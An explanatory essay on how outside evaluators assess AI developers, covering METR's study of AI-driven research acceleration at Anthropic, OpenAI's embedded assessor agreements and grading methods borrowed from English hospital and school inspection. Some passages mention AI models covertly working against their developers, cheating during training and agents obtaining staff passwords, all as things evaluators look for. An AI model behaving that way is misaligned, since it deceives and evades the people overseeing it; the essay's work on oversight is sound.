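If *k* is 12 and *f* is 55 percent, the overall speedup is about 2.0. The other 45 percent might be time spent waiting for a model to finish training or for managers to decide what to try next. An engineer could therefore be right that her own work goes 12 times as fast, and METR could also be right that the company moves only twice as fast.

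But she may well be wrong about her own work. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower and pointed to METR's research showing that programmers tend to overestimate such gains.

The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation, under which Anthropic would be just as happy without its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Some employees may have been thinking only of how much code they wrote. An interviewer could have avoided much of this confusion by asking what a person had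 finished that week and how long each task would have taken without AI.

The interviews were more useful for explaining the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet do much research by itself, which test scores alone could not have revealed. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. METR called this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

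METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant ones but was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team that left after two weeks might have reported one of those earlier views. Evaluators who plan a short visit should probably limit themselves to questions they can settle in that time.

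### What readers of METR's report could check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

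Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate and decide whether the method makes sense. They have much less to work with if they doubt the conclusion that progress could accelerate further, because the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter either, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

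Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

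This is a serious argument, because a detailed explanation of how to accelerate AI research would help anyone who wanted to do so. But it applies better to training methods than to an overall figure, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a competitor. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about what the report revealed, because it was about to sell shares to the public (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A second evaluator could read the full version under the same promise of secrecy and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

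Six weeks before the report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned against relying on evaluators' private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is still young, that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring the danger. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the standards should be, and a trustworthy verdict can only partly replace it.

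METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the speedup was greater than that. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

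METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this themselves. An evaluator who has read both versions can at least tell them in which direction the redacted one is misleading, even if the redacted details stay secret.

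### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 mostly concern how its models behave during training and when staff use them internally. The table summarises the four agreements as thezvi quotes them. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and *reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for good results.

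| Assessor | Task | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: six people, four months | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models, to monitor training runs and find faults | Embedded researchers, using Goodfire's own software | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers; it will publish some lessons |
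| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce: six weeks | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI; a longer assessment may follow in early 2027 |

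OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Transluce's second assessment would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bring it much closer to an evaluation of the company.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, under the same restriction. An outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI's real reason for either was embarrassment. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly how such limits affected its work. Apollo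 calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI also decides which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An engineer therefore can't use Apollo to report a problem without her managers finding out.

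Apollo cannot publish even what approved employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an approved researcher mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days in September. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and, if it found one, publish the finding without relying on the researcher. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the researcher said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

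The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every rumour. It works reasonably well for events that leave a record. But if the researcher adds that she kept quiet about the monitor because the last person to complain had lost a promotion, no log would confirm her motive, and OpenAI would have little reason to. The rule therefore restricts evaluators most on questions of culture, where they rely most on interviews.

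A request for confirmation could also expose the person who spoke. If only three approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI would have a short list of suspects as soon as Apollo asked about it. Assessors could reduce this risk by requesting statements on several subjects at once, including some that nobody had mentioned to them.

### Whether this is "employee-like" access

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four agreements fell well short of this. She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

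Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims. The company added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

For comparison, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement was separate from the study of acceleration, for which Anthropic had much wider rights to redact, and from its plans with Accenture.

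| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |

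The encouragement to staff described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* may matter as much as the office passes, because an engineer who has permission to speak may still hesitate if she suspects her manager would rather she didn't. These are only written terms, however, and METR's experience over several months will be a better guide to what Anthropic's staff are willing to tell it.

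OpenAI's assessors do not have employee-like access in the ordinary sense, and Transluce has said the same about its own pilot. OpenAI may still have kept its separate commitments under an accord with the White House, which calls for independent assessment of its safety controls. ITPro reports that the company said the assessments support those commitments. thezvi found this claim plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a retreat from it.

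Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. To find out whether a model cheated during one training run, METR needs the transcripts of that run much more than Slack messages. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but still thought the four projects were reasonable collaborations. But to grade how OpenAI responds to warnings, evaluators would need to read what its staff write to each other and talk to people the company had not selected.

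OpenAI also had reason to be nervous about such conversations. ITPro reports that California had just sued the company and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Anything an employee told an assessor about that culture might interest the state's lawyers. A company in that position legitimately needs legal advice, but the dispute over its culture also gives evaluators a stronger reason to want independent interviews.

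### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. All three later criticised the agreements with the four assessors. They argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company was abandoning Altman's promise.

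One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He recalled asking colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly committed the company to something much broader, and said nobody had a good answer.

The dismissals could have been justified. An employee of an AI developer can do real harm by sharing the wrong file, even with a well-meaning outsider, and a company that never enforced its confidentiality rules could hardly let evaluators in. The three researchers also have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI. An outsider can't judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly without knowing what they shared and what they had permission to share.

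Even if the dismissals were fair, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, as thezvi also suggests. Suppose an engineer knows that three colleagues were dismissed for something they told outsiders, but doesn't know what it was. Her safest course is to say as little as possible, even about matters the company would let her discuss. Evaluators might then hear of few problems and assume she is content when she is only being cautious.

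To address this, a visiting team could ask OpenAI for a written list of what employees may tell evaluators and a promise not to penalize anyone who keeps to it. In each interview, the team could ask whether the person had seen the list and believed the promise. It could also ask to see how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar information with a supplier or a business partner. If they had received only a warning, the company would have to explain why sharing it with safety researchers was worse.

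## From findings to a grade

By the end of a visit to the developer that promised "appropriate" monitoring of its agents, the evaluators might have 40 findings, ranging from trivial to alarming. They weigh the findings, grade each area of the developer's work, combine those grades if they want a single overall grade, and state how confident they are in the result.

### Weighing the findings

A finding counts for more if it could lead to greater harm (its *severity*) or if it affects more of the company (its *spread*). It makes more sense to let severity limit the grade and use spread to decide within that limit than to multiply the two. For example, one ignored warning of a possible catastrophe might limit the area to a 2, and several might reduce it to a 1. Multiplying can give the same score to findings that hardly anyone would call equally bad. If evaluators rate both from 1 to 4, careless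 labeling of routine alerts by engineers throughout the company scores 1 × 4 = 4, and a manager's single failure to act on a warning that agents had obtained staff passwords scores 4 × 1 = 4.

Spread is hard to judge because a single event can have a company-wide cause. The manager may have been ill that week, or he may have wanted to protect a bonus that depended on the release date. If every manager has the same bonus, the problem is widespread even though the evaluators found only one case.

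Evaluators also need to notice when two findings describe the same problem. Slow weekend responses could lower the grades for both monitoring and incident response, so the developer would be marked down twice for one understaffed rota. A strength can offset a weakness only if it prevents the harm that the weakness could allow. Automatic blocking can make up for slow responses to alerts in a way that excellent building security can't.

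### Grading one area

Words such as "good" give evaluators little guidance, so each level needs a description. A four-point scale for the monitoring of agents might look like this.

| Grade | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| 4 | The monitor covers every agent that could do serious harm, staff respond in time at any hour, and they look for gaps and close them |
| 3 | Coverage and responses are as good, but staff usually learn of gaps from outsiders |
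| 2 | A serious incident could go unnoticed for days, but managers know this and have begun to fix it |
| 1 | A serious incident could go unnoticed for days, and managers don't know or haven't acted |

A developer may fit most of the description of one level and part of another. Evaluators can award the level that fits best overall, or they can require a developer to satisfy every part of a level's description before awarding it. Choosing the best fit makes it easier to excuse a serious gap. Requiring every part lets a small omission decide the grade, which encourages developers to treat the description as a checklist.

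The descriptions above set an absolute level, which suits safety better than grading a developer against its peers. A missed attack does the same harm whether or not competitors' monitors would have missed it too. If grades were relative, the best of a bad group would get the top grade, and no grade would change if every developer improved equally. Comparison is easier, though, because evaluators can see what other companies do, and it is still useful for showing what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues' scores can help with that.

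Absolute standards can be harder to meet in some circumstances than in others. *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported, based on more than 3,000 inspections, that English schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to be downgraded. These schools may be doing worse work, or inspectors may be marking them down for problems they didn't create. An AI developer has less claim to allowances for its circumstances. If its models are unusually dangerous, it chose to build them, and the public needs correspondingly strong safeguards.

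Evaluators also have to choose whether to grade a developer's current practices or how those practices are changing. One developer's monitoring might be a 2 and improving, while another's is a 3 but the company has just dismissed half the team that runs it. A reader might reasonably prefer the first. But if evaluators raise a grade because of a plan, they give credit for work that the company hasn't done and may abandon after the report appears. They would do better to grade what exists and report the direction of change separately, much as INPO's managers forecast how each area of a plant will change.

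### Combining the areas

Suppose the evaluators have graded a developer in five areas. It gets 4 for security, 4 for testing its models, 3 for monitoring, 3 for incident response and 1 for acting on staff warnings. The mean is

(4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 3.0

Another rule is to average the area grades, round to a whole grade, and cap the result at one step above the lowest area grade. This developer's lowest area grade is 1, so its overall grade is 2. The table applies both rules to this developer and three others.

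| Area grades | Mean | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.2 | 3 |

The mean hides a serious weakness, because the developer that ignores warnings gets the same 3.0 as one that is sound in every area. The mean also gives every step on the scale equal value. The developer could raise its mean to 3.2 either by improving its monitoring from 3 to 4 or by raising its worst area from 1 to 2, and improving monitoring might be much easier than getting managers to listen.

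The limit can be unfair in the other direction, because it gives the developer that is strong in four areas the same grade as one that is poor in every area. It also makes the overall grade depend heavily on one judgement. If the 1 should have been a 2, correcting it raises the mean by only 0.2 but raises the limited grade from 2 to 3.

Mistakes of this kind become more likely as the number of areas grows. If evaluators have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly giving each area a 1, the chance of at least one such mistake is 41 percent with five areas (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65 percent with ten. Adding areas to a scheme like this therefore makes it harsher, perhaps unintentionally.

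The better rule depends on how the areas relate to each other. If managers ignore warnings, good monitoring is largely wasted, so a limit makes sense. If the score of 1 were instead for keeping tidy training records, the developer might still be quite safe, and the mean would describe it better. Evaluators could therefore apply the limit only to areas that the others depend on, as long as they choose those areas before the visit.

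Missing evidence can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the developer refuses to let evaluators ask anyone about warnings, and the evaluators leave that area out. The mean of the other four grades is 3.5, which rounds to 4. The lowest remaining grade is 3, so the limit no longer has any effect. The developer has raised its overall grade from 2 to 4 by refusing to cooperate.

To prevent this, evaluators could give the lowest grade to any area where a developer withholds evidence without a good reason. That would be unfair if the evaluators ran out of time or the law prevented disclosure, so in those cases they can mark the area "not graded" and show how much the missing grade could change the overall grade. The missing grade could be anything from 1 to 4, so the overall grade with the limit could be anything from 2 to 4, and readers would know not to rely on it.

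### How England's health inspectorate does it

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries in England. It rates them outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Inspectors ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led, and rate it on each of these five *key questions*.

Under a scoring system that CQC decided in 2026 to abolish, each key question had several narrower *quality statements*, which inspectors scored from 1 to 4. They calculated the total as a percentage of the maximum and converted that percentage into a rating, according to CQC's *Assessing quality and performance*.

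A service needed at least 88 percent to be "outstanding" on a key question, 63 to be "good" and 39 to avoid being "inadequate". Scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 come to 15 out of 20, or 75 percent, which is "good". But CQC did not want averages to hide poor care, so a single 1 limited a "good" result to "requires improvement". The invented developer would therefore have ended up on the second-lowest level, as it did with the limit above. The protection was weaker for services with very high totals, since one with seven 4s and a 1 would score 91 percent and could still be "good".

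CQC combines the ratings for its five key questions into an overall rating by counting. Under its guidance for health services, one "inadequate" among four to eight ratings normally limits the overall rating to "requires improvement" or below, and two normally make it "inadequate". With nine or more ratings, it normally takes two to limit the overall rating and three to make it "inadequate". The higher thresholds partly offset the extra chances to fail that come with more ratings, but they also mean that one "inadequate" among nine may not affect the overall rating.

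The rules for care homes have a gap. An overall "good" normally requires that no key question is "inadequate", while an overall "inadequate" normally requires two. A home that is outstanding on two questions, good on two and inadequate on one fits none of the published rules, so inspectors must use judgement. They consider how far the problem extends, how it affects people, how risky it is, whether the provider has already acted, and whether they trust the provider to fix it. If they depart from the rules, they must explain why in the report. AI evaluators could do the same, because rules written in advance limit favouritism and a written explanation makes exceptions visible.

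CQC also limits its ratings when it finds a breach of regulations. If it issues a formal notice requiring action, the area concerned can normally be rated no better than "requires improvement". After a more serious warning notice, the area is normally rated "inadequate", according to CQC. An evaluator of AI developers could apply a similar limit when a company has broken its own safety framework.

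In March 2026, after a consultation that drew 1,703 responses, CQC decided to abolish the scores. About 80 percent of respondents supported the changes to how it inspects and rates. CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* explains that inspectors will look at all the evidence on a key question together and rate it directly, using written descriptions of each rating. The scores had implied more precision than inspectors could deliver, since no one can reliably tell care that scores 62 percent from care that scores 63. However, providers can check a sum of scores more easily than an inspector's judgement. CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* describes pilots intended partly to find out whether providers can understand how inspectors reached their ratings.

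### Stating the date and the confidence

An overall grade can look newer than the evidence behind it. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* gives the example of Wythenshawe Hospital, whose overall rating dated from 2023 although three of its five key-question ratings were from 2019. "Outstanding" ratings were the oldest, at nearly five years on average, while "inadequate" ones were about a year old. At an AI developer, even a one-year-old area grade might describe models and safeguards that no longer exist. Evaluators should date each area's grade separately and withdraw any grade that is too old.

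Evaluators should also keep their confidence separate from the grade. If they give an area a cautious 2 or 3 because they are unsure about it, readers can't distinguish that grade from one based on strong evidence of middling performance. A clearer report would give the developer a 1 for acting on warnings and say that confidence is low because the grade depends on interviews with two employees and the company withheld the relevant messages. It could add that if the two employees were mistaken, the area would be a 3 and the overall grade would rise from 2 to 3. The developer would then know which evidence to produce to challenge the result.

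### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of the institute's scorecard, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. They used public documents, news reports, safety benchmark results and a 35-question survey.

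The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), information sharing (ten), and safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (four each). *Existential safety* concerns a company's plans for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Seven researchers and governance experts did the grading, each in the domains they knew best. They gave every company a letter from A+ to F in each domain, based on absolute standards, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the graders' marks for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores, weighted equally, to get the overall score.

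| Company | Overall | Score | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
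| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

Anthropic would have received an A if the graders had scored companies relative to one another. They used an absolute standard instead, so its grade shows that they thought even the best company was far from adequate. Existential safety was the weakest domain, and the six companies below Google DeepMind all failed it.

Because the domains count equally, the top three companies' good marks for sharing information made up for much of their weakness in existential safety. If the overall grade were capped at one step above the worst domain grade, the top three would keep their grades if a step were a whole letter. If a step were a third of a letter, as from D+ to C-, Anthropic and OpenAI would both drop to C- and Google DeepMind to D+.

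The letters also exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only just below 2.3, the usual American value of a C+. The institute's commentary still calls it a C+ in one place. The institute had also added a grader and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall was due to OpenAI's conduct.

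Not answering the survey could lower a company's grades in two ways. Taking part was one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and not answering also left the graders with less evidence in other domains. All five companies that answered ranked above the four that did not. That doesn't prove that answering raised their grades, since companies with more to report are probably more willing to answer.

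The institute had no fixed rule for missing evidence. On whistleblowing, some graders found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. A site visit could help with all three problems.

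The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Suppose four graders gave a company B, B, D and D in one domain. The average would be a C, the same as if all four had given it a C, but the company would have much more reason to dispute the result. Publishing the range of grades in each domain would show how far the graders disagreed without naming any of them.

Mistral, a French company in the index for the first time, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases *open models*, which users can download and modify. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in AFP's report, which NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. He said he was "very disappointed" by Mistral's last place and that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer.

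Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder once they have their own copy. But a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open. Openness also can't explain the whole result, because Z.ai and Alibaba release open models too, and both received a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Tegmark's reply shows that Mistral had a chance to make its case, but does not address whether the indicators were fair. Since the graders chose their own weights and their marks are secret, Mistral can't work out how much any indicator lowered its grade.

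### Why England's schools no longer get a single grade

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate, along with grades for separate areas. In November 2022 it inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading and downgraded the school from outstanding to inadequate because of concerns about safeguarding (protecting children from harm). The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life. A coroner concluded in December 2023 that the inspection had contributed to her death (Local Berkshire, *Ofsted continue single phrase judgments despite scrutiny*).

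Ofsted's rule for combining grades was stricter than the limit in the example above. A school that was good or better in its general provision could still be graded inadequate overall if its safeguarding was ineffective, according to the government's reply to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Ofsted's work with schools* (2024). Such a rule is defensible because excellent mathematics lessons do not make up for failing to protect a child. But the one-word grade that most people heard then described only the school's worst area, and a school graded inadequate could lose its management.

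In January 2024 the committee called for an alternative to the single grade, one that would better capture how complex a school's performance is. The Conservative government of the time refused. Schools Week's *Politicians and media would draw own conclusions if Ofsted grades scrapped* reported its argument that, without an overall grade, officials, politicians and the media would draw their own conclusions from the text of the reports. Tes' *Heads* adds that the education department valued single grades for following changes across the country and recognising the work of school staff.

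A new Labour government abolished the overall grade for state schools that September. In the announcement, *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*, education secretary Bridget Phillipson called single grades "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". Fewer than four in ten parents and 29 percent of teachers supported them, according to The Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024). A single grade can also be uninformative because so many schools or colleges share it. A critic writing in FE News' *From Here to Maturity?* complained that over 70 percent of providers had received the same grade out of Ofsted's four, so a college near the bottom of the range usually looked no different from one near the top.

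For a year, schools received four area grades and a separate judgement on safeguarding. Ofsted then introduced *report cards*, which have no overall grade. CMS's *Ofsted reforms move ahead* lists six areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and well-being, and leadership and governance. Inspectors grade each area on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional" and judge safeguarding as met or not met.

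Parents seem to like the change. In a YouGov poll that FE News reported, 67 percent preferred the report cards to the old reports, and 66 percent still wanted Ofsted to grade schools on a scale. But the extra grades may contain less information than they appear to. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that inspectors had graded just 5 percent of schools as having both strengths and weaknesses. Quality in the different areas may be correlated, since a school with poor leadership will probably have poor teaching too. Inspectors may also form a general impression and let it influence every grade. If AI evaluators saw the same pattern, they could have different people grade some areas separately and check whether the grades were still correlated.

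The distress that helped bring about the change has continued. LBC's *Head teachers demand Government halts graded Ofsted inspections* describes a head teachers' union survey of more than 5,000 people, in which nearly three-quarters of school leaders thought inspections had got worse over the past year. The union wants short written reports without grades. It also objects to Ofsted's "secure fit" approach, which requires a school to meet every part of a standard, because it sees this as box-ticking that restricts inspectors' judgement.

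An Ofsted-commissioned survey by an independent research company was more favourable. Among recently inspected providers, 81 percent agreed that the report card accurately described what it was like to be a pupil there. However, about four in ten said the inspection had harmed their own or their staff's mental wellbeing a fair amount or a lot. Both surveys may be biased, since the union is campaigning against the grades and Ofsted wants its reform to succeed, but both found considerable strain. Ofsted is planning further changes, some of which may wait until September 2027 (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*).

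A version of the government's original argument would probably apply to AI developers too. If evaluators published five area grades, journalists would average them, and the average would conceal any grade of 1. Evaluators can make this harder by reporting the most important requirements as met or not met instead of grading them, as Ofsted did with safeguarding. One such requirement might be that warnings reach someone with the power to stop a release. The invented developer would then have two 4s, two 3s and a "not met", which can't be averaged into a 3.

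## How far evaluators agree on the same evidence

Two evaluators could follow the same rules for weighing findings and combining areas and still give a developer different grades. Researchers have measured how often inspectors of hospitals, nursing homes, pharmacies and schools agree with each other. The results range from near-perfect agreement to worse than chance, partly because the researchers tested different things.

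### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two evaluators agree, but it can make them look much more reliable than they are. If both evaluators ignore the evidence and each calls a random 90 percent of a developer's findings "adequate", they will agree on 82 percent of the findings on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Krippendorff's alpha, or 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ).

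For example, two evaluators judge ten findings. They agree that six are adequate and two are inadequate, and they disagree about the other two, so Dₒ is 0.20. To find Dₑ, imagine writing all 20 judgements on slips of paper and putting them in a hat. Fourteen slips say "adequate": twelve from the six agreed findings and one from each disputed finding. The other six say "inadequate". The chance that two slips drawn from the hat differ is

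(14 × 6 + 6 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 168/380 ≈ 0.442

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.442, or about 0.55. The evaluators agreed on 80 percent of the findings, but they still disagreed a little under half as often as they would have by chance.

If all eight agreed findings had been adequate, the hat would have held 18 "adequate" slips and two "inadequate" ones. Dₑ would have been 72/380, or 0.189, and alpha would have fallen to −0.06. The evaluators would still have agreed on 80 percent of the findings, but they would never have agreed that something was wrong, which is what a safety evaluation most needs them to notice. The low alpha wouldn't prove that they were bad at recognising problems, because the developer might have had too few for these ten findings to be a good test.

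When grades are ordered, alpha can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. One common version squares the number of steps between two grades, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 4.

### 286 hospital inspectors and ten short cases

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, used alpha to measure agreement among hospital inspectors for CQC, England's health inspectorate. In 2013 and 2014, CQC was piloting a method that relied on expert judgement within broad standards instead of a detailed checklist. The researchers sent ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports to people who had just inspected hospitals, and 286 of them (65 percent) judged all ten. They assigned each extract to one of CQC's five areas (safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership) and rated it from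 "inadequate" to "outstanding".

The inspectors answered alone. The researchers then simulated teams by grouping individual answers and taking a majority vote.

| | Alpha for individuals | Alpha for groups of five | 95% confidence interval for groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| Area | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.75 |

The confidence intervals are wide because there were only ten vignettes. Larger groups were more consistent about areas, with an alpha of 0.46 for three people and 0.51 for four, but the mix of professions in a group made almost no difference. It also didn't matter much whether the group took a simple vote or followed its CQC leader unless the others outvoted the leader.

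Agreement also depended heavily on the vignette. In one, 93 percent of inspectors chose "good", while in another, 51 percent chose "requires improvement" and 48 percent chose "good". Two inspectors picked at random would agree about 87 percent of the time on the first vignette and about half the time on the second. Two teams of five, each deciding by majority, would agree more than 99 percent of the time on the first, but still only about half the time on the second. Adding people to a team makes it more likely to reach the majority view, but this helps little when inspectors are almost evenly split.

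The low agreement on which area a finding belongs to can change an overall rating, because CQC now usually gives a lower one for two "inadequate" areas than for one. Suppose two teams find the same two failures at a hospital and consider each bad enough to make an area inadequate. One team files both under safety, and the other files one under safety and one under leadership. The second team's overall rating will probably be lower, although the teams agree on what happened and how serious it was.

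Many facts belong in more than one area. An inspector told the researchers that a lack of interpreters makes care less safe, less responsive and less effective. Merging effectiveness, caring and responsiveness into one area raised alpha for groups of five from 0.55 to 0.72, though with so few vignettes the improvement was not statistically significant. If a manager at an AI developer ignored a warning about a gap in monitoring, evaluators could lower the grade for monitoring or the grade for acting on staff warnings. They would have to agree on which area such findings belong in. CQC's teams mostly discussed ratings and left the choice of area to individuals or pairs.

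### What the hospital inspectors disagreed about

Boyd and colleagues also observed nine inspections and interviewed more than 60 inspectors and hospital staff. A major cause of disagreement was how much weight to give a hospital's circumstances. Some inspectors wanted to make allowances for new leaders who had inherited deep problems and needed time to fix them. CQC's policy was to rate the current quality of care, not recent action or trends, but one adviser said a borderline "inadequate" service might move up a level if it was clearly improving.

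One hospital department had three "never events" in six months, serious errors that a hospital should always be able to prevent. A junior doctor on the inspection team asked how anyone could call the department good. Two senior colleagues thought its measures to prevent another such event were the best they had ever seen. They all knew the facts but disagreed about whether a good response could make up for the errors.

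Inspectors also interpreted the rating labels differently. Some defined an "outstanding" service as one they would travel 100 miles to use. Others compared a hospital with those they knew, which varied from inspector to inspector. Some found "requires improvement" contradictory, since every service should be trying to improve. Leadership was particularly hard to rate because inspectors weren't sure whether to assess the people running a ward or those running the whole hospital.

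Professional background explained little of the variation in ratings, although some inspectors seemed to rate high or low across several vignettes. Experience didn't reliably improve agreement, and in some cases more experienced inspectors disagreed more. An organisation that grades AI developers therefore can't assume that hiring experienced people will make its grades consistent.

The inspectors often felt that they agreed. One team leader was amazed that his team had disagreed on only one of 40 ratings. But people who have discussed a hospital for days will converge, and another team might have settled on different ratings. The researchers saw some discussions run short of time, some members take little part and some views become more polarised.

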